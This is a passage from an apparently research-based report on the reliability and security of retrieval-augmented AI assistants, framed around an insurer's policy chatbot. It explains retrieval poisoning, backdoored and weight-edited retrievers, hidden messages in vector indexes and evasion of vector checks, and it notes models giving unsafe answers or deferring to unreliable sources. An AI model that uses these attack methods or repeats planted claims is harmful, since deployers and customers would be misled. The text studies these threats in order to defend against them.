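Searching this way becomes much harder in a larger collection. On a subset of 100 questions, accuracy fell by 13.6 points when the collection doubled to 200,000 documents. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was down to 37.5%, and the agent ran out of permitted commands on 20 questions. *MExAS* (2026) also found that agents do worse at finding target documents in a large corpus. *CORE*'s lead over another search system with GPT-5.4 grew from 3.5 points on the original collection to 12.3 on one with 553 million documents. A corpus-search agent from October, described in *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026), combines embeddings and BM25 to find its starting points.

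Newer agents therefore depend less on a particular embedding model when the collection is small, but they still need good search when it is large. Xue and colleagues found that the choice of language model mattered more than the search tool in 96 coding tasks, where the agent could search a single project's files. An insurer with a few thousand pages of booklets is in a similar position, but one that rents web search can't run grep on the web. Some newer models also still perform very differently depending on the retriever. GLM-4.7, which Tevatron lists with a test date of December 2025, scored 33.3% with BM25 and 50.2% with embeddings.

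### Harmful questions

Retrieval can make a model less safe, although many people assumed that trustworthy documents would make models safer by keeping them from making things up. For *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a study done at Bloomberg, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without documents from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. The rate was still 7.9% when the documents themselves were safe. An, Zhang and Dredze suggest that a harmless text on a dangerous subject may prompt a model to recall harmful information from its training. In Tech Brew's *A common hallucination-proofing measure could have unintended consequences*, Amanda Stent of Bloomberg says that companies need not give up retrieval but should add safeguards.

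*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) confirmed part of this result with five small open models. The models received the documents directly, so no retriever could affect the outcome. Each model answered 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a set that included the harmful answer, with documents on the same topic that did not contain the answer, and with documents on unrelated, harmless topics. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three automated judges flagged it.

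All five models gave unsafe answers most often when one of the documents contained the harmful answer. Documents on the same topic without the answer clearly raised the rate only for Qwen-2.5-7B. Phi-4's rate rose slightly, and the other three models stayed at about their usual rates or below. Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents, for instance, but with the same-topic documents, its answer stated that they did not contain the information and then listed steps anyway. Unrelated documents made every model safer, so the length of the text alone does not explain the problem. The Bloomberg finding about harmless documents seems to hold for only some models.

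A safety test without retrieval would have been misleading for Qwen. It was the third safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe when given documents containing the harmful answer. Both studies got their clearest results from small models, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

Neither study compared retrievers, since An and colleagues used only BM25. But if models give more unsafe answers when they receive harmful text, a better retriever can make a system more dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a generator answers 5% of harmful questions unsafely when the harmful document is missing and 40% when it is present. If the old retriever finds the document for 20% of such questions, the rate of unsafe answers is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%. If the new one finds it for 70%, the rate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5% = 29.5%. A standard retrieval test would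 show only a large improvement in recall. The risk also depends on the documents being searched. An insurer's policy booklets contain few dangerous instructions, but its fraud department's files may well explain how people stage accidents.

### An acceptance test for the insurer

An acceptance test is a set of checks that a buyer runs before putting a new part into use. The insurer could start with 1,000 real customer questions for which its staff have written down the right answers and the passages that support them. It would keep the corpus, the generator and the instruction the same, but give each retriever settings that suit it, because settings can change how far one retriever leads another. Xue and colleagues' embedding model led BM25 by 0.121 when both searched short pieces of code, but by only 0.034 when BM25 could search whole files.

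The following results are invented.

| Check | Old retriever | New retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 10 on 1,000 customer questions | 82% | 91% |
| Correct answers to the same questions | 940 | 960 |
| Unsafe answers to 200 dangerous questions | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong answers to 100 questions with a planted false passage | 22 | 31 |

The supplier's own test would cover only the first row. The second row shows a net gain of 20 answers, which could mean that the new system fixed 50 of the old one's errors and introduced 30 new ones. In that case, the standard error of the difference is about √(50 + 30), or 9, so the gain is probably real. But someone should read the 30 new errors before the launch. The insurer may decide to accept errors about opening hours, but not about filing deadlines. New errors are common even when the average improves a great deal. When Li and colleagues replaced their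 retriever, the new system gave wrong answers to 76 questions that the old one had answered correctly.

Xue and colleagues tried several ways to predict which of two retrievers would handle each question better, including using language models as judges, and none worked. Merging the two rankings by a fixed rule did better than either retriever alone, and this held on 539 questions that they had set aside for a final test. An insurer could therefore keep its old retriever alongside the new one, if it is willing to pay for both.

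Questions that the generator can answer from its training reveal little about either retriever. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a way to find these questions by letting an agent search while blocking the documents that support the answer. The insurer can do the same by temporarily removing the 30-day clause from its test corpus.

The dangerous questions should include ones the insurer's customers really ask, such as when they can switch the electricity back on. The set also needs harmless questions that sound dangerous, or a system could pass by refusing everything. It should also include questions that would reveal unfair treatment of particular groups, since Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *No Free Lunch* that retrieval undermines models' fairness "even for vigilant users".

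For the last row, the insurer adds known falsehoods to a copy of its corpus, such as a broker's page that gives the deadline as 90 days. It tests the system both with and without the correct booklet in that copy. The system should give the right deadline when the booklet is there, and at least express doubt when it is not. The false pages must never get into the live index. If the new system repeats more of the falsehoods than the old one, the insurer can use the methods for tracing faults to find out whether the retriever or the generator caused the increase.

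Given these figures, I would expect a careful insurer to postpone the swap until it has dealt with the unsafe answers, perhaps by sending dangerous questions to staff. A dental practice can't afford a test of this size, but it can put 50 questions to its chatbot in an afternoon. If a fault affects one answer in ten, that test has a more than 99% chance of revealing it. Both businesses may need their supplier's permission first. Microsoft's enterprise terms, for example, restrict using search results to evaluate AI models and services.

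### Updates that nobody announces

A test result applies only to the version the insurer tested. If the insurer downloaded its embedding model, it can check the file's hash to confirm that the model hasn't changed. If it rents the model, the supplier can change it at any time and may have promised no more than reasonable efforts to announce changes.

The insurer can detect many of these changes with little effort. It can send the same 100 sentences to the rented model every night and compare the vectors with those it stored on the day of the acceptance test. A difference larger than rounding error suggests that the supplier has changed the model. With a hosted index, the insurer can upload a small set of documents that it never edits and check whether the same queries still return them in the same order. This would also reveal a change to settings like the two that mattered so much for BM25.

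Rented web search is harder to monitor, since its results change whenever the web does. The insurer can still repeat a fixed set of questions and count the wrong answers. Suppose it asks 500 questions a night and normally gets 20 wrong answers. If the questions are treated as a random sample, that count has a standard deviation of about 4.4, so an alarm set at 30 would seldom go off by chance. But it would miss a rise in the error rate from 4% to 5% on most nights. When the alarm does go off, the insurer can repeat the full acceptance test and, if it has kept the old retriever, switch back to it.

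### A fault on 100 questions in a million

Suppose the new retriever fails on 100 of every million questions, all of them about flood deadlines under one old policy. Even if the old retriever handled all 100 correctly, average accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 96.00% to 95.99%. A random sample of 1,000 questions has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including even one of them. With 830 questions, as in *BrowseComp-Plus*, the chance is 8%.

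The insurer would need about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers this fault. It could expect three failures from the fault and some 1,200 wrong answers from other causes, so it would probably not notice those three.

A new retriever can raise average accuracy and still lose customers money overall. If, out of a million answers, it corrects 10,000 about opening hours and spoils the 100 about flood deadlines, accuracy rises by 0.99 percentage points. But if each wrong opening time costs a customer €10 and each wrong deadline costs a customer a €20,000 kitchen, the swap saves customers €100,000 and loses them €2 million.

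The remedy is to choose questions by how much harm a mistake would do, and to report the results for each subject separately. If 500 of the million questions concern flood deadlines, the fault affects one in five of them. A test with 20 randomly chosen questions on that subject would miss it only 1.2% of the time (0.8²⁰). An insurer that left out those 20 questions could hardly claim to have been careful, since the Hamm court expected Aesthetify to foresee that patients would ask about its doctors' qualifications. The method fails if the fault lies in a subject that nobody thought to test, and someone who tampers with a retriever can choose such a subject.

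## Whether indexes and retrievers can be secured against tampering

Someone who wants the insurer's assistant to answer "90 days" can plant a document in the corpus, change the vectors stored in the index, or alter the retriever's weights, the numbers inside the embedding model that determine how it turns text into vectors. Anyone who can edit a web page that the assistant searches may be able to plant a document. Changing a vector requires write access to the index, and altering the weights requires control of the model file before the insurer installs it. A defence against one of these attacks often does little against the other two.

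### Planted documents

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) describes two conditions that a planted text has to meet. The retriever must rank it among the top *k* passages for the chosen question, and the generator must give the wrong answer after reading it. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, texts that only resembled the question always reached the generator but misled it just 3% of the time. Texts that only made a convincing false claim succeeded 69% of the time, because the retriever missed about half of them. Texts written to meet both conditions succeeded 97% of the time.

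Researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions in each of three datasets, whose collections held 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. When Google's PaLM 2 generated the answers, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three datasets. With GPT-4, the rates were 97%, 93% and 92%. The attacker did not need to have access to the generator or the other documents, or to know which retriever the system used.

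Five planted texts among millions could be effective because the retriever sent only five passages to the generator. The planted texts usually filled all five places, so the generator received no evidence against the false answer. Although the models tested were from 2023, the attack is still worrying because it is so narrow. When the team asked 1,000 other questions, the retriever fetched a planted text for only 0.3% of them and none of the answers changed, so an insurer monitoring its average accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

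Zou and colleagues tried four defences. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%. A test for unnatural wording failed because GPT-4 had written much of the planted text, which read normally. Deleting exact duplicates changed nothing, since no two planted texts were the same. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five worked better because most of them were genuine, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of the questions in one dataset, and every answer took more computation.

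Later attacks need only one document per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that plants a text claiming that the right answer is outdated and the wrong one is current. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested this attack on GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, with 921 questions and the full collection of 2.7 million passages. An ordinary RAG system that read ten passages gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it answered correctly without the attack. The rate was 24.4% for a system in which the same model could write code to search through all the passages on the topic. Without the attack, both systems answered about 92% of the questions correctly.

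A stronger generator might resist tampered content better. Korn cites a benchmark in which systems built on Claude were markedly harder to mislead than others. But a business that wants a cheap chatbot may well choose a small model, and Korn's results suggest that how it builds the system can matter a great deal.

These texts are also hard to filter because an honest update reads the same way. The insurer would write "Older booklets give 90 days, but the limit is now 30" after changing its policy. A filter that rejected such sentences would reject the correction along with the attack. To tell them apart, the insurer needs a record of who added the text.

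*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tests a text of at most 100 words that names the right answer and then denies it. It compares this attack with four other single-document attacks on eight models from four vendors, and no attack was the strongest everywhere. An insurer that tests its assistant against one attack therefore learns little about the others. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 61% to 91% for an invented story about how the accepted answer came to change. But its collections held only about 115 to 9,100 genuine passages, so the planted text competed with far fewer passages than in Korn's test.

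### Altered retrievers

Retrievers also help AI coding assistants by finding example code for the generator to adapt. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who publishes an altered retriever on a site such as Hugging Face and waits for developers to download it. When a request contains a chosen word, such as "file", the retriever favours code that carries a hidden marker. The attacker also has to get some vulnerable code with this marker into the collection the retriever searches.

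The marked code made up less than 0.05% of the collection, but it reached the top five results in 51.29% of the targeted cases when the attacker knew what the collection contained. The team reports similar success when the attacker did not know. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model then wrote insecure code in more than 40% of the targeted cases, while results for other requests hardly changed. An earlier attack of this kind reached the top five only about 1% of the time and was easily found by detection tools, which seldom found the new one. Because the new attack requires both planted code and an altered retriever, a developer who controlled what entered the collection could have stopped it without detecting the altered retriever.

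Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (June 2026) that an attacker can tamper with a finished retriever by editing its weights. They changed 1.6% of the weights of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a free embedding model, so that it favoured five chosen passages for each of 100 questions. The table gives the results on Natural Questions, with the small open model Mistral-7B as the generator.

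| | Favoured passages in the top five | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original retriever, clean corpus | 0 | 3% | 39% |
| Original retriever, favoured passages added | 2.65 | 73% | 12% |
| Edited retriever, favoured passages added | 4.93 | 98% | 0% |

Planting the passages therefore caused most of the damage on this dataset, and editing the weights added another 25 percentage points. The editing mattered more on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions for which the original retriever had found only 1.87 of the five passages. It raised the share of answers the attacker wanted on that dataset from 47% to 93%.

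For other questions, the average number of correct passages in the top five changed by only 0.0024. The average could hide changes, since a question that gained a correct passage would cancel out one that lost one. Further training on harmless data did not remove the alteration, and the retriever still returned 4.80 favoured passages on average. An insurer that adapts a downloaded model to its own booklets can't assume that doing so will remove such an alteration.

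Document filters miss such an attack because they check the passages for strange wording, repetition or contradictions, while the alteration is in the weights. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker could also favour a passage already in the corpus, although their experiments used added ones. If that passage were the insurer's withdrawn booklet, a filter that checks for forged text would find nothing wrong, because the booklet is genuine.

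### Altered vectors

Even if the retriever and the documents haven't been tampered with, someone can change the vectors that represent the documents in the index. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) examines how an employee could steal data this way. The employee is allowed to add documents to a company's index but can't copy confidential files out of the building, so they encode a secret in tiny changes to the vectors and later decode it from a backup of the index.

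An attacker can leak information by slightly rotating an index's vectors to hide messages in them, without changing the assistant's answers. In Wanger's test, the right passage came first for 82.8% of questions both before and after the rotation. Simple statistical detectors caught cruder changes but did no better than chance on small rotations. The main detection tests used only 68 passages from invented company documents, but the result for rotations also held on two public collections with more than 26,000 passages in total. Rotations that hid longer messages were easier to detect.

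Wanger surveyed seven vector stores, the databases and software libraries that hold retrieval indexes. Most restrict logins and encrypt connections, but none has a built-in check for altered vectors. Someone with write access could therefore alter vectors to change which passages rank first, which could lead the AI to give wrong answers.

Wanger proposes a scheme called VectorPin, which uses digital signatures to detect changes to vectors. The company that creates a vector signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature covers a hash of the vector, a hash of the source text, the name of the embedding model and the date. If someone later changes even one number in the vector, the check fails. Wanger acknowledges that the scheme does not help if an attacker steals the key, changes the text before the model embeds it, or persuades the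 company to sign a bad vector.

*Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, November 2026) examines the last of these weaknesses. It considers a publisher that delivers documents with precomputed vectors and signs both. A dishonest employee could pair a harmless text with a vector that does not belong to it. The signature would be valid, and a reviewer who read the text would see nothing wrong.

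The obvious check is to embed the text again and compare the two vectors. But the same model can give slightly different numbers on different machines, and many indexes store vectors in a compressed form that changes them further. A checker therefore has to accept small differences, and an attacker can use whatever difference the checker accepts. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis worked out how much this gives away. For each question *q*, let the margin *m*(*q*) be the angle by which the right passage beats its closest rival. If the checker accepts any vector whose cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least *τ*, the attacker can turn the rival's vector towards the question by an angle of up to arccos *τ*. The share of questions on which the rival can overtake the right passage is then

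$$H(\tau)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[m(q)<\arccos\tau\big]$$

where *Q* is the set of questions for which the right passage normally ranks first, and the bracket counts 1 if the margin is smaller than the accepted angle and 0 otherwise.

In the insurer's example with embedding model A, the question lies 16.3° from the current booklet's 30-day passage and 30.5° from the withdrawn booklet's 90-day passage, a margin of 14.2°. A checker that accepts a cosine of 0.95 lets the attacker turn a vector by 18.2°. Turning the 90-day passage's vector that far toward the question brings it within 12.3°, so it ranks first. A checker that requires 0.99 allows a turn of only 8.1°, which is too small to change the ranking.

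Real margins are usually smaller. On a standard set of questions, the median margin was 5.2° for one embedding model and 7.4° for another, so even a tolerance of 0.99 left 75% of the questions exposed for the first model and 55% for the second. These figures count each question separately, and one altered index would not mislead the assistant on all of them at once.

The researchers also attacked a heavily compressed index of 57,638 documents made with FAISS, a widely used search library. They altered vectors for 60 questions. All 60 passed a check just loose enough to accept every honest vector, and the attacker's document ranked first for a quarter of the questions. A stricter method caught all 60 and, in the team's samples, also accepted every honest vector. In this method, the checker embeds each text itself, compresses the result the same way as the index, compares the compressed codes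 and then stores its own version.

An insurer with its own documents is safer computing the vectors itself than accepting someone else's. This takes little computing power. A Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, took 73 seconds to embed 1,745 passages with a small model. But recomputing the vectors only helps if the insurer's copy of the embedding model has not been altered, since an altered model would bias the new vectors too. An insurer that rents a hosted index may be unable to see the stored vectors, in which case only the supplier can check them.

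### What each safeguard can prove

| Safeguard | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a model file or index snapshot | The file is identical to the one the insurer approved | Someone may have altered it before the approval |
| Digital signature | The holder of a certain key issued the file, and nobody has changed it since | The signer may be mistaken or dishonest, or a thief may have the key |
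| Bill of materials | Which parts and versions the system is supposed to contain | A listed part may be unsafe or altered |
| Write controls | Only certain accounts are allowed to change the corpus or index | An authorised person may add false text, or someone may steal an account |
| Recomputing the vectors | Each vector matches its text under the insurer's embedding model | The text may be false, or the model altered |
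| Voting over passages | Most of the passages that answer the question agree | Most of them may be wrong |

None of these safeguards verifies that a document is true. If the insurer signs an index that still contains the withdrawn booklet, the file will pass every check and the customer may still be told "90 days".

A hash protects a downloaded retriever only if the insurer has something reliable to compare it with. If an attacker edits a popular model and uploads the copy elsewhere, the copy's hash will differ from the one the original publisher lists. If the attacker instead releases the altered model under a new name as an improvement, there is no clean original to compare it with, and the attacker can sign the file like any other publisher. Liu and colleagues therefore want deployers to check a retriever's behaviour as well as its origin and file. Behaviour is the hardest to check, because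 an attacker can target questions that nobody thinks to test.

Signatures could be very useful in a dispute between companies, which could otherwise blame each other. Suppose a supplier delivers a signed index to an insurer, which later finds a vector that does not match its text. If the signature is still valid, the insurer's staff could not have altered the vector after delivery without the supplier's key, so the supplier has to explain either its own process or the loss of its key.

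A bill of materials lists the software parts of a product. CycloneDX, a common format for such lists, has covered AI models and datasets since 2023. For the insurer's assistant, the list should name the embedding model and its version, the software that splits documents, the index snapshot and any outside search service. If researchers discover that a popular embedding model is an altered copy, every deployer with such a list can check within minutes whether it uses that model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing the embedding model's name and version beside the vectors, because changing the model makes the old similarity scores meaningless without producing an error message. The list is less useful for rented search, since the supplier can change the service without changing its name.

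Write controls are the most direct defence for the insurer's own corpus. Few employees need permission to change policy booklets, and the insurer can require a second person to approve each change. The same work on data governance warns that restricting access to the documents does not protect their vectors, so the vector store needs its own permissions. These need to cover adding vectors as well as editing them. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes an attack in which a few vectors added near the centre of all the others are retrieved for most questions, whatever their subject.

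Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested several such controls together on updates to an offline assistant's documents. Signatures, version numbers and approval by several editors stopped all 12 attempts to tamper with the structure of an update. An automatic content check did worse, holding back a harmless addition and mishandling a poisoned one. The insurer still needs someone to read what goes into its corpus. On the open web, it can only limit the assistant to sites it trusts.

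### Filtering passages and taking a vote

The remaining defences apply after a bad passage has reached the search results. Filters try to remove it before the generator reads it. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) lists several, including one that rates passages as more trustworthy if other sources agree with them and another that looks for unusual patterns in how the generator reads them. The paper also describes an attack that trains a model to write false passages that still work after a system has cleaned, re-ranked or paraphrased its inputs.

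Another defense is voting, in which the generator answers the question several times, each time from a separate passage or small group of passages, and the software combines the answers. One planted passage can influence only one vote. If four passages say "30 days" and a planted one says "90 days", the right answer wins by four to one. For some versions, researchers can prove that a limited number of bad passages cannot change the result.

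That proof does not help if the attacker exceeds the limit. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, planted texts usually filled all five places, so the false answer would have won nearly every vote. A single planted text can also defeat a vote when few passages address the question. If only the current booklet gives the correct deadline and the other three passages discuss payments, the correct and false deadlines get one vote each. Outdated web pages could also outvote a booklet that the insurer has just changed, unless the insurer gives its own documents priority.

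Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences, including a voting system, a filter and an instruction to read the passages sceptically. The defences often made the attacks less successful, but each let some through in some settings.

Defences can also make ordinary answers worse. Korn built a system in which ten copies of the model each read one passage and then debated the answer. It gave no answer to 41.4% of the questions even when nobody had planted anything, though Korn's version differed from the original design, which may partly explain the failure. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that filters that group similar passages and discard many of them reduced attacks but made the system much less useful on questions it could answer only from the documents. Questions about an insurer's policies are of this kind.

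Attack success rates alone do not show whether a defence makes some answers worse. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without planted texts, and with and without each defence. Some defences prevented attacks on some questions but caused the system to give the attacker's answer on others. Which defence performed best also depended on how the researchers judged success. An insurer that buys such a filter should therefore ask the supplier how many correct answers it spoils as well as how many attacks it stops.

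### Official guidance and actual use

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used security advice, lists weaknesses in vectors and embeddings among the main risks for applications built on language models. It warns of poisoning by insiders and unverified data providers. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that OWASP recommends regular audits of the knowledge base but does not specify how to tie a stored vector to its text. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations to track where the data in their AI systems comes from and to sign trusted changes to it.

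Such advice makes it harder for a deployer to argue that nobody could have foreseen a poisoned corpus. It helps less in deciding whether the deployer should have signed every vector, because the tools are new and Wanger found no vector store that offers this by default. Wanger's survey did not cover checks that companies build for themselves, so some may already have them. Wanger, who wants others to adopt VectorPin, compares this to cloud storage that was open to the public by default until enough companies had leaked data, and expects vector stores to add such checks only after similar incidents.

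For now, the security measures a court can reasonably expect will depend on the deployer. An insurer can restrict who edits its booklets, record the hash of its embedding model and compute its own vectors without buying anything new. A dental practice that rents a complete chatbot can control only what it uploads, so it has to rely on its supplier to protect the index and the retriever.

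## Whether models can be trained to doubt text of unknown origin

Security measures cannot keep out every false document, so the generator will sometimes receive one. Its response depends partly on how it was trained to handle two separate problems, hidden instructions (such as "Tell the customer to call this number") and false claims (such as the broker's 90-day deadline). A fixed rule against obeying retrieved text is enough for instructions, but the model has to judge which claims to accept.

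### Training against hidden instructions

OpenAI trains its models to follow its published rule on instructions reliably, using an instruction hierarchy, an order of authority that puts its own rules first and search results last. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the hierarchy as a shrinking set of permitted responses. Every response is permitted at first, and each message, from highest authority to lowest, removes the responses that would break its instructions. If an instruction would leave no permitted response, the model ignores it.

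Each training exercise pairs a high-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, with a short program that checks whether a response obeyed it. A second model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the model being trained disobey, tests it and revises it. The model being trained then answers several times and receives a reward for each answer that passes the check. It could also score well by refusing everything, so some exercises give no reward for refusing harmless requests that only look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the instruction describes as not confidential.

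This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted to the model, the score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Performance on ordinary requests fell slightly, with GPT-5-Mini's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 71% to 66%.

But the method cannot teach a model to doubt the broker, because the broker's 90-day claim contains no instruction and so removes no response from the permitted set. The hierarchy also ranks roles in a conversation, not sources, so the broker's page and the insurer's booklet get the same rank if the assistant finds both with the same search tool. A program can check from the response alone whether a model revealed a PIN, but checking whether 90 days is the right deadline requires information from outside the response.

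### Which sources models favour

Models already favour some sources over others without any special training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using fictional people, companies and buildings so that the models could not know the answers from training. Each model saw two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and had to choose between the values. The researchers then attached an invented source to each table and measured how much the probabilities of the answers changed. They showed every pair in both orders, because position can also affect the choice.

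All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals last, whether named people or social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. This pattern could help an insurer that labels its passages but hurt one whose software drops the titles, because the broker's page may still carry the broker's name.

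Repetition reversed the ranking. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, all the models moved towards it and away from the government's version, by 30 percentage points on average, even though the second copy came from the same user and so added no evidence. When two different users agreed but shared a single table, the shift was only about 6 points. The models therefore responded mainly to the repeated text and much less to the number of people who agreed.

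Ordinary RAG systems can produce such repetition by accident. Passages in OpenAI's hosted index overlap by half unless the deployer changes the setting, so most sentences in a long document appear in two passages. If the retriever returns both, the generator receives "90 days" twice. However, a single repeated sentence may have a smaller effect than the whole tables repeated in the experiment.

A prompt that told models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, on 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables. Each example came in two versions, one with each table shown once (*U*) and one with a table repeated (*R*). Training minimised

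$$L=0.2\,D\big(t(U)\,\|\,s(U)\big)+0.8\,D\big(t(U)\,\|\,s(R)\big)$$

where *t* stands for the original model's answer probabilities, *s* for the copy's, and *D* measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the copy close to the original on ordinary prompts. The second pushes it to answer the repeated version as the original answered the unrepeated one.

The team combined the trained copy with a prompt about credibility. In tests that set a government source against an unsourced table, repetition shifted the original model's answers by 45.9 points and the combined system's by 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%. The combined system kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. Training had used only newspapers and named people, so the effect carried over to kinds of source absent from training.

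This improves a model by making its ranking of sources more stable, but it doesn't make the ranking more accurate. If the original model ranks a popular newspaper above a specialist broker who is right, the trained copy will probably do the same.

### How far a source should change an answer

To judge whether a model gives a source too much weight, one needs to know the right weight. For a multiple-choice question, Bayes' rule supplies it. Suppose a question has four options, and a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If option A is right, the source names it with probability *r*. If A is wrong, the source names it with probability (1 − *r*)/3. When the source names A, the odds of A (the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong) should therefore change by this factor:

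$$\frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}}=\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}=\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so its answer should not change the odds. An answer from a source that is right 40% of the time should double the odds that the answer is correct, which raises a probability of 50% to 67%. If a source is right only 10% of the time, its choice is evidence against that answer and should cut the odds to a third, which lowers a probability of 50% to 25%.

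In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly a suggested answer sways three small open models. They added a hint to exam questions, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)", and had the models reason and answer hundreds of times with and without it. Hints from a dog swayed the models about as much as hints from a friend, and one model wrote in its reasoning, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." Hints from a professor swayed them more than either.

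They then told two of the models, Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen 3.5-2B, how accurate the source was, and compared the effect with the factor that Bayes' rule gives. Converted from the logarithms in which the paper reports them, the average effects on the odds were:

| Stated accuracy | Correct factor | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
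| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54.0 |

Gemma's reaction hardly depended on the stated accuracy. Qwen came close to the right factor for a very good source but followed a useless one far too readily. Both models moved towards an answer even when the prompt stated that its source was never right. They could move away from option X when a professor said that the answer was *not* X, so their difficulty was in inferring "not X" from a low accuracy percentage.

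Warnings reduced the influence of the hints but did not eliminate it. The researchers put the dog's and the professor's hints into a mock web page and warned that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. For Qwen, the dog's hint then multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7 instead of 7.5, and for Gemma, the professor's hint multiplied them by about 8 instead of 37. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the odds still rose by about half. That last result is less clear because the prompt stated what the malicious actor *thinks*, and a liar may privately believe the right answer.

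Writing "web results may be unreliable" into an insurer's instruction may not remove the problem. But the models tested have only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the hints contained no evidence beyond the source's opinion.

### Tests on larger models

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) ran a similar test on larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning switched off where possible. They used 5,000 questions in English and four Indian languages. They measured how often a model that had answered a question correctly without a hint switched to a wrong option after reading that a source with a stated accuracy had chosen it.

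| | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Switching was often reasonable when the source was 90% accurate, so switching least there does not necessarily make GPT-5.4 the most robust model. The questions have up to ten options, and with ten, a source that is right 90% of the time should multiply the odds that its answer is correct by 0.9/(0.1/9) = 81. The models got only 43% to 59% of the questions right on their own, so they had good reason to defer to it. Claude and Gemma reacted to the stated accuracy in the right direction, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen barely reacted to it. The lowest switching rates may be noise, since the study did not measure how often a model switches to the same wrong option without a hint.

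A stated percentage is an unusually clear label. More often, a model sees only a website's name and has to know how reliable the site is. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 132 real news sites and 13 models, up to GPT-5. They asked for a number, told the model that one of the sites gave a different number, and asked again. If a model weighed its sources well, it would change its answer more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones. In comparisons between two sites, the models did so 51% to 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were tiny.

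Newer and larger models were no better at this. They were better at identifying which claims were closer to the truth, and GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers. This suggests that models resist a false claim mainly when they have already learned the correct answer in training, which is little help with facts they haven't learned, such as a deadline in one company's policy.

These results seem to contradict the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. The results probably differ because Schuster's models only had to tell a government agency from a social media account, and had no prior knowledge of the facts. Telling a careful news site from a careless one is harder. When asked to rate the sites, the models here did moderately well (their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with expert ratings), but they made little use of this knowledge when answering. They used sources better when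 told to rate the source before reconsidering their answers, and a deployer can easily add that instruction.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, also found that models can detect a flaw in a source without acting on it. They showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure such as customer retention. One source supported its estimate with impossibly precise statistics. When asked to review that claim alone, all six models nearly always identified the flaw in the retention example. But when combining the four sources, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the source with impossible statistics almost the same weight as one with valid statistics (0.67 and 0.68, on a scale where 1 means adopting the source's figure).

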